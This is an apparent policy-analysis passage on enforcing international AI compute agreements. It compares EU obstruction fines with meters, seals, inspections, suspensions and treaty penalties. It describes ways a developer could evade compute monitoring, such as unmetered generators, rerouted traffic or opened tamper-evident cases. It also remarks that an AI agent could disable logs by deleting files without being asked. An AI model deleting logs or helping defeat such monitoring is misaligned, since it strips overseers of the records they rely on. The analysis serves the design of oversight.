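The check covers only work that uses thousands of chips for months. Much of the equipment does not exist yet or has had little testing, and Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around it until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections can often replace the missing technology in the meantime.

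The other check is closer to a dawn raid. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would make states register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors, cameras and meters could monitor the registered chips continuously, and the operator would have to switch the chips off if the treaty's technical body could not establish what they were doing. The draft also provides for inspections of suspected secret sites at 24 hours' notice.

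The draft cites nuclear safeguards as a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras in nuclear facilities.

### What would count as a broken seal?

Each of the main kinds of obstruction in the Commission's cases has a fairly close counterpart in a data centre.

| In a competition inspection | In an AI check | What inspectors would see |
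|---|---|---|
| Somebody breaks the seal on an office door (E.ON, Suez) | Somebody opens the tamper-evident case around a meter or server, or covers a camera | A damaged case or a gap in the recording |
| Somebody diverts email before it reaches the mailbox (EPH) | Somebody powers chips from an unmetered generator, or routes their traffic around the device that records it | Normal readings from every meter |
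| A company does not say how it is organised or which IT systems it uses (alleged against Temu) | A developer does not say which clusters it rents, or does not produce the records of a training run | No answer, or a partial one |

The diverted account is the most worrying of these because the inspectors' equipment keeps working perfectly. In Prague, an empty inbox revealed the diversion, but inspectors would find a second power cable only if they looked for it. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest supplementing meters with physical inspections for hidden cables and backup generators.

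It is easier to punish a firm for not answering a request if the law already specifies which records the firm must keep. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes that developers keep meeting notes, code changes and a record of what their chips ran, and give inspectors selected records on request. A developer with this duty could not say, as Brenntag did in France, that the data had never existed in the requested form. Scher considers record-keeping easier to introduce than permanent auditors but weaker as evidence, because the developer writes the records itself.

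### Why copy the competition rule?

Suppose inspectors find on Monday morning that somebody has opened the cases around the meters at a data centre with 10,000 H100s. The operator says a technician replaced some fans and the chips were idle all weekend. The draft treaty limits a training run to 10^24 operations, which those chips could have performed in about 56 hours at half their rated speed. Without meter readings, the inspectors may never learn whether the chips performed that many.

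Under the rule that the courts applied to E.ON, the opened cases would be an offence whatever the chips had been doing. This is the best reason to copy the competition rule, because a weekend of unrecorded computing may leave no evidence anywhere else, whereas a missing document may survive in a competitor's files.

The competition rule also allows fines for negligence, which helps because technicians, contractors and automatic software updates can all disable a meter or a log without orders from management. An AI agent can do the same by deleting files without being asked. Under the rule, the developer would be responsible for what any of them did.

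Finally, a fine based on turnover grows with the developer, and larger fines could also make detection more likely if whistleblowers received a share. Scher recommends paying them as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, with 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, a fine of 1% of turnover would be $200 million, and the whistleblower's share would be $20 million to $60 million. The same share of California's $1 million fine would be at most $300,000. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, so a developer would have to trust many people not to report it for the reward.

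The rule's weakness is false alarms, which E.ON claimed to have suffered. The Commission seals a few rooms a year, while an AI treaty might need tens of thousands of seals. If one seal in a thousand failed each year, 23,000 seals would produce 23 false alarms a year. Baker and colleagues warn that an honest developer may also be unable to account for all its estimated computing if inspectors overestimate its chips' efficiency. If they assume 50% efficiency and the developer achieves 40%, a fifth of the expected work will seem to be missing.

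A regulator that fined every discrepancy would soon fine honest companies. It would be safer to reserve automatic liability for physical interference, such as an opened case, and to treat a gap in the accounts as a reason to investigate. Even for an opened case, the developer should be able to avoid a fine by showing it took proper precautions.

### One percent of which year?

EU obstruction fines depend on sales in the preceding business year. This works well enough for an energy company, but Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Multiplying each quarter by four gives rough annual figures of $5.6 billion and $68 billion.

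| Quarter | Revenue | Annualised | 1% of the annualised figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $56 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $68 billion | $680 million |

A regulator using the earlier revenue rate could fine Anthropic at most $56 million, which is about 0.08% of its revenue at the later rate, or roughly seven hours of sales. Fortune (2026) put second-quarter revenue at $787 million in 2025 and more than $11.5 billion in 2026, so the maximum fine would have risen from about $31 million to $460 million.

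The lag depends partly on the date of the decision, because the maximum fine is based on sales in the year before the decision, not the year before the offence. A decision in December 2026 would use Anthropic's 2025 sales, while one in January 2027 would use its 2026 sales. Its 2026 sales had already reached about $33 billion by the end of September, going by the quarterly figures and growth rates that Nolan reports. A few weeks' delay would therefore raise the maximum from about $56 million to more than $330 million for the same conduct.

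The regulator could avoid this by using turnover from the latest four quarters, or the latest quarter's turnover multiplied by four. The second method would follow growth more closely, but one unusually large contract could inflate the fine.

A bigger problem than the lag is that even a $680 million fine is small beside Anthropic's available funds and spending commitments. At the end of September, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. A company that signs such contracts expects far higher revenue than it has today. If it were tempted to evade a check, it would compare the fine with those future sales. The AI Act's 3% ceiling would triple the amounts in the table, but they would still be small by comparison.

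### Who could ignore the fine?

A laboratory funded by investors may have almost no turnover. If it has $10 million in sales, a fine of 1% of turnover is $100,000, however many chips it runs. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal law that would cover developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development, according to Quartz (2026). The law would also tie penalties to global revenue. It would therefore cover a laboratory that spent more than $1 billion on research and development and sold nothing, but the laboratory's fine would be close to zero unless the law also set a minimum.

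A state-backed developer may have plenty of revenue but no reason to fear a fine, because the state can refund it. If the state both owns the developer and collects the fine, the money only moves between its own accounts. Scher distinguishes three groups that might break an AI agreement: secret state projects, established developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources. Turnover-based fines suit the established developers, which generally obey the law and have revenue to lose, but are of little use against the other two groups.

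Collecting the fine can also be difficult. If a developer keeps its offices, chips and bank accounts outside the EU, the Commission's main leverage is access to European customers. A developer that earned $100 million a year in profit from those customers would lose less by leaving the EU market for six years than by paying a $680 million fine.

Evading an AI check also differs from obstructing a cartel inspection in what the company stands to gain. A company that obstructs a cartel inspection mostly wants to avoid a fine, so its gain and the penalty for obstruction are comparable sums. A developer that evades an AI check may get a more capable model than its rivals, and it keeps the model after paying the fine. If that model is worth $5 billion and the regulator catches half of all evasion, the fine would have to be $10 billion to offset the expected gain, or about 15% of Anthropic's annualised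 revenue. And if the developer or its government mainly wants military power, or wants to be first to build superintelligence, there may be no fine large enough to outweigh the gain.

Slow decisions weaken the deterrent further. The Commission took between 13 and 28 months to impose its four obstruction fines, while the 10,000 chips in the example above need 56 hours. By the time it is fined, the developer could have finished the model, copied it and used it to build the next one. If the danger is an attack or a loss of control, a later fine does not undo the harm. A company that expects to be destroyed or to become enormously rich before the decision has little reason to care about the penalty.

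All this assumes that inspectors know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably find sites using more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They also cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites and located the facilities for 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it traced 15.7 million of the chips to their owners. Inspectors can't seal a secret site or send it requests, so its owner isn't obstructing an inspection. The law would have to make failing to declare the site a separate offence.

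Large fines can also encourage developers to look for loopholes. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how the cost of complying with the AI Act gives companies a reason to avoid its requirements, while the heavy penalties give them a reason to stay within its wording. Under a computing threshold, developers could do this by keeping each cluster just below the limit. The draft treaty forbids splitting up chips for this purpose, but inspectors would have to distinguish clusters kept small to evade the rules from ordinary small data centres.

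### What could replace or strengthen the fine?

#### Minimum sums

A fixed minimum fine is the simplest way to deal with low revenue, because it would guarantee that even a laboratory without sales paid something. The AI Act's €15 million figure is an alternative ceiling, not a minimum, so the Commission can set a fine at any amount below it.

The burden of a minimum fine depends on how small a developer the law covers. At the 2025 price, 2,000 H100s cost about $62 million, so a $15 million minimum would be severe but bearable for their owner. For someone with 17 chips, just enough to come under the draft treaty, it would be almost 30 times the price of the hardware. A university department could go bankrupt because someone carelessly covered a camera. The minimum should therefore rise with the number of chips. Firms would also find it harder to understate their chip count than their revenue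 if inspectors had already counted the chips.

#### A share of computing expenditure

A regulator could instead base the fine on what the developer spends. If a laboratory with no sales spends $1 billion a year on computing, a 10% fine is $100 million. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, shows one way to measure this spending. The text on Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* page values the computing used to train a model at average cloud prices, regardless of the price the developer negotiated.

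The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, defines development spending more broadly. The text from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the developer accounts for them. If fines were based on this definition, a developer that spent more on security and testing would risk a larger penalty. Excluding those items would fix that but give developers a reason to relabel ordinary training as testing.

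Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities in counting cost and computing create loopholes of this kind. A more basic problem is that a developer hiding a training run will also hide its cost. The regulator could base the fine on turnover or computing expenditure, whichever is higher, so that a developer would gain little by understating one of them. But the regulator would need access to contracts with chip makers and cloud providers, which are trade secrets valuable to competitors.

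*Position* (2025), a paper proposing that developers release small "analog" versions of their most advanced models, suggests scaling fines by the model's impact. Such fines would reflect the harm more closely than fines based on turnover or spending, but nobody can measure the impact of a secret model that its developer has not yet used.

#### Daily penalties

Daily penalties suit cases where a developer is still refusing to admit inspectors or hand over a file. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026). At its third-quarter revenue of about $185 million a day, Anthropic would bring in $1 million in about eight minutes. Refusing one request for a full year would cost it up to $365 million, or about 0.5% of annualised revenue.

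Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would set a maximum penalty of $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. At its 2026 rate, Anthropic sells that much in under three hours. The EU's formula of up to 5% of average daily turnover would allow a daily fine of about $9.3 million at the 2026 rate but less than $0.8 million at the 2025 rate, so it needs the same correction for growth as the one-off fine.

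A daily penalty can harm a developer that cannot comply, perhaps because the data never existed, or that has a good reason not to, such as customers' medical records in the training data. Because the total grows every day, the developer may give up a valid objection before a judge has heard it. The penalty could instead start only after a judge has ordered the disclosure, but that would give a dishonest developer a few more days or weeks.

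#### Switching off the chips

Suspension is the only one of these fixes that can prevent harm as well as punish it. It works against a laboratory with no revenue, and a friendly government's money does not replace lost training time. The draft treaty's rule that unverifiable chips must be switched off is also easier to apply than a fine, because inspectors do not have to show that anyone is at fault.

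Baker and colleagues would reserve precautionary pauses for extreme cases because of their economic cost. A pause that stopped all of a developer's sales would cost it more than 1% of annual revenue within four days, whether or not it had done anything wrong. It would also hurt hospitals, companies and others that use the models. The milder version in *Position*, a temporary ban on releasing new models, would spare existing customers but would do little about a model the developer uses only internally.

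A regulator could limit the damage by suspending only training, and only on chips that it can't account for, while existing models continue to serve customers. A short time limit that only a judge could extend would protect developers from a faulty meter. But inspectors would need good measurements to tell training from ordinary use, and a developer could disguise one as the other. Rivals could also try to get a competitor shut down, so Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any such action.

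Despite these drawbacks, suspension seems a better response than a fine when somebody has disabled the monitoring. The developer can end the suspension by restoring the equipment and showing what the chips did while the monitoring was off, so it has a reason to act quickly. A fine arrives a year or two later.

#### Personal liability

Scher suggests that developers should regularly submit statements in which at least five employees from different divisions attest that no forbidden research is under way. His model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law under which chief executives and chief financial officers certify their company's accounts and face criminal penalties for false statements. This would be cheap and would give the five employees a personal reason to ask questions. Scher doubts it would work against a highly competent adversary, who could choose five people unaware of the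 research.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2026, is much harsher. People who try to violate or circumvent its bans would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", according to Sen. Sanders's office (*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Scher guesses that criminalizing certain AI research would cut effort on it to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

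The threat of prison can deter people who would never pay a company's fine themselves, including those at a laboratory with no revenue. But prison works only against an identifiable culprit, and an honest researcher may refuse to sign a statement about colleagues' work for fear of being jailed over a mistake. Dissolving a company can't be undone if a court later finds that the meter was faulty. Arthur Andersen, for example, won its appeal too late to save the firm.

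#### Treating refusal as evidence

Baker and colleagues mention that a regulator could presume that a party which refuses to cooperate has broken the underlying rule, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and could also punish the refusal itself. The presumption would remove the benefit of refusing for a developer with something to hide, because refusing would no longer lower the chance that the authorities prove the breach.

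The presumption would help only with open refusals, because a developer that secretly bypassed a meter would appear to be cooperating. The presumption would also be hard on innocent developers, who may refuse because a foreign inspector might steal model weights worth billions, or because the request might go beyond what the law allows.

A developer should therefore be able to rebut the presumption without handing over its secrets, for example by submitting the disputed run to the secured cluster that reports only a pass or a fail. If it also refused to do this, the inference of guilt would be much stronger. Until such clusters are reliable, the presumption would often force developers to choose between revealing their most valuable secrets and being found to have broken the law.

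When the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues list a sequence of weaker responses, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to a partial penalty. They suggest the partial penalty so that nobody can hide a serious breach among many small, doubtful ones. But it would sometimes punish a developer for a run of bad luck with its sensors.

### A treaty cannot fine a company

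Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, an AI treaty would bind only states, so each state would need a national law to fine its companies. The draft treaty requires every state to have an agency that penalises forbidden research, and to pass whatever laws the agency needs. The penalties must be proportionate and sufficient to deter, but the draft sets no amounts. This clause covers the research, not interference with inspectors, so national parliaments would have to create a separate offence for opening a meter or refusing a request.

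States would be legislating against some of their own most valuable companies. A state that wanted to attract developers could set a trivial fine and still claim to have a penalty. The treaty could prevent this by fixing a minimum rate, such as 1% of turnover or 10% of annual computing expenditure, whichever was higher. States would probably resist, because they seldom let other countries decide what penalties their courts impose.

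International inspectors who found an opened meter would then have to report it and wait for the host state to act. If it did not act, other states would want to know whether its government was slow or had been involved from the start. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations themselves. Providers and governments can normally detect violations sooner than foreign inspectors can, so a government's silence would be a sign of complicity. Other states could impose sanctions or export controls, or stop complying themselves, but each of these responses would also hurt the states that chose it.

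Under the draft treaty, a government could also block an inspection before it began. Surprise inspections of suspected sites need the agreement of the whole executive council, which at first consists only of the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection on its own territory, and a company there could then not be fined for obstructing it.
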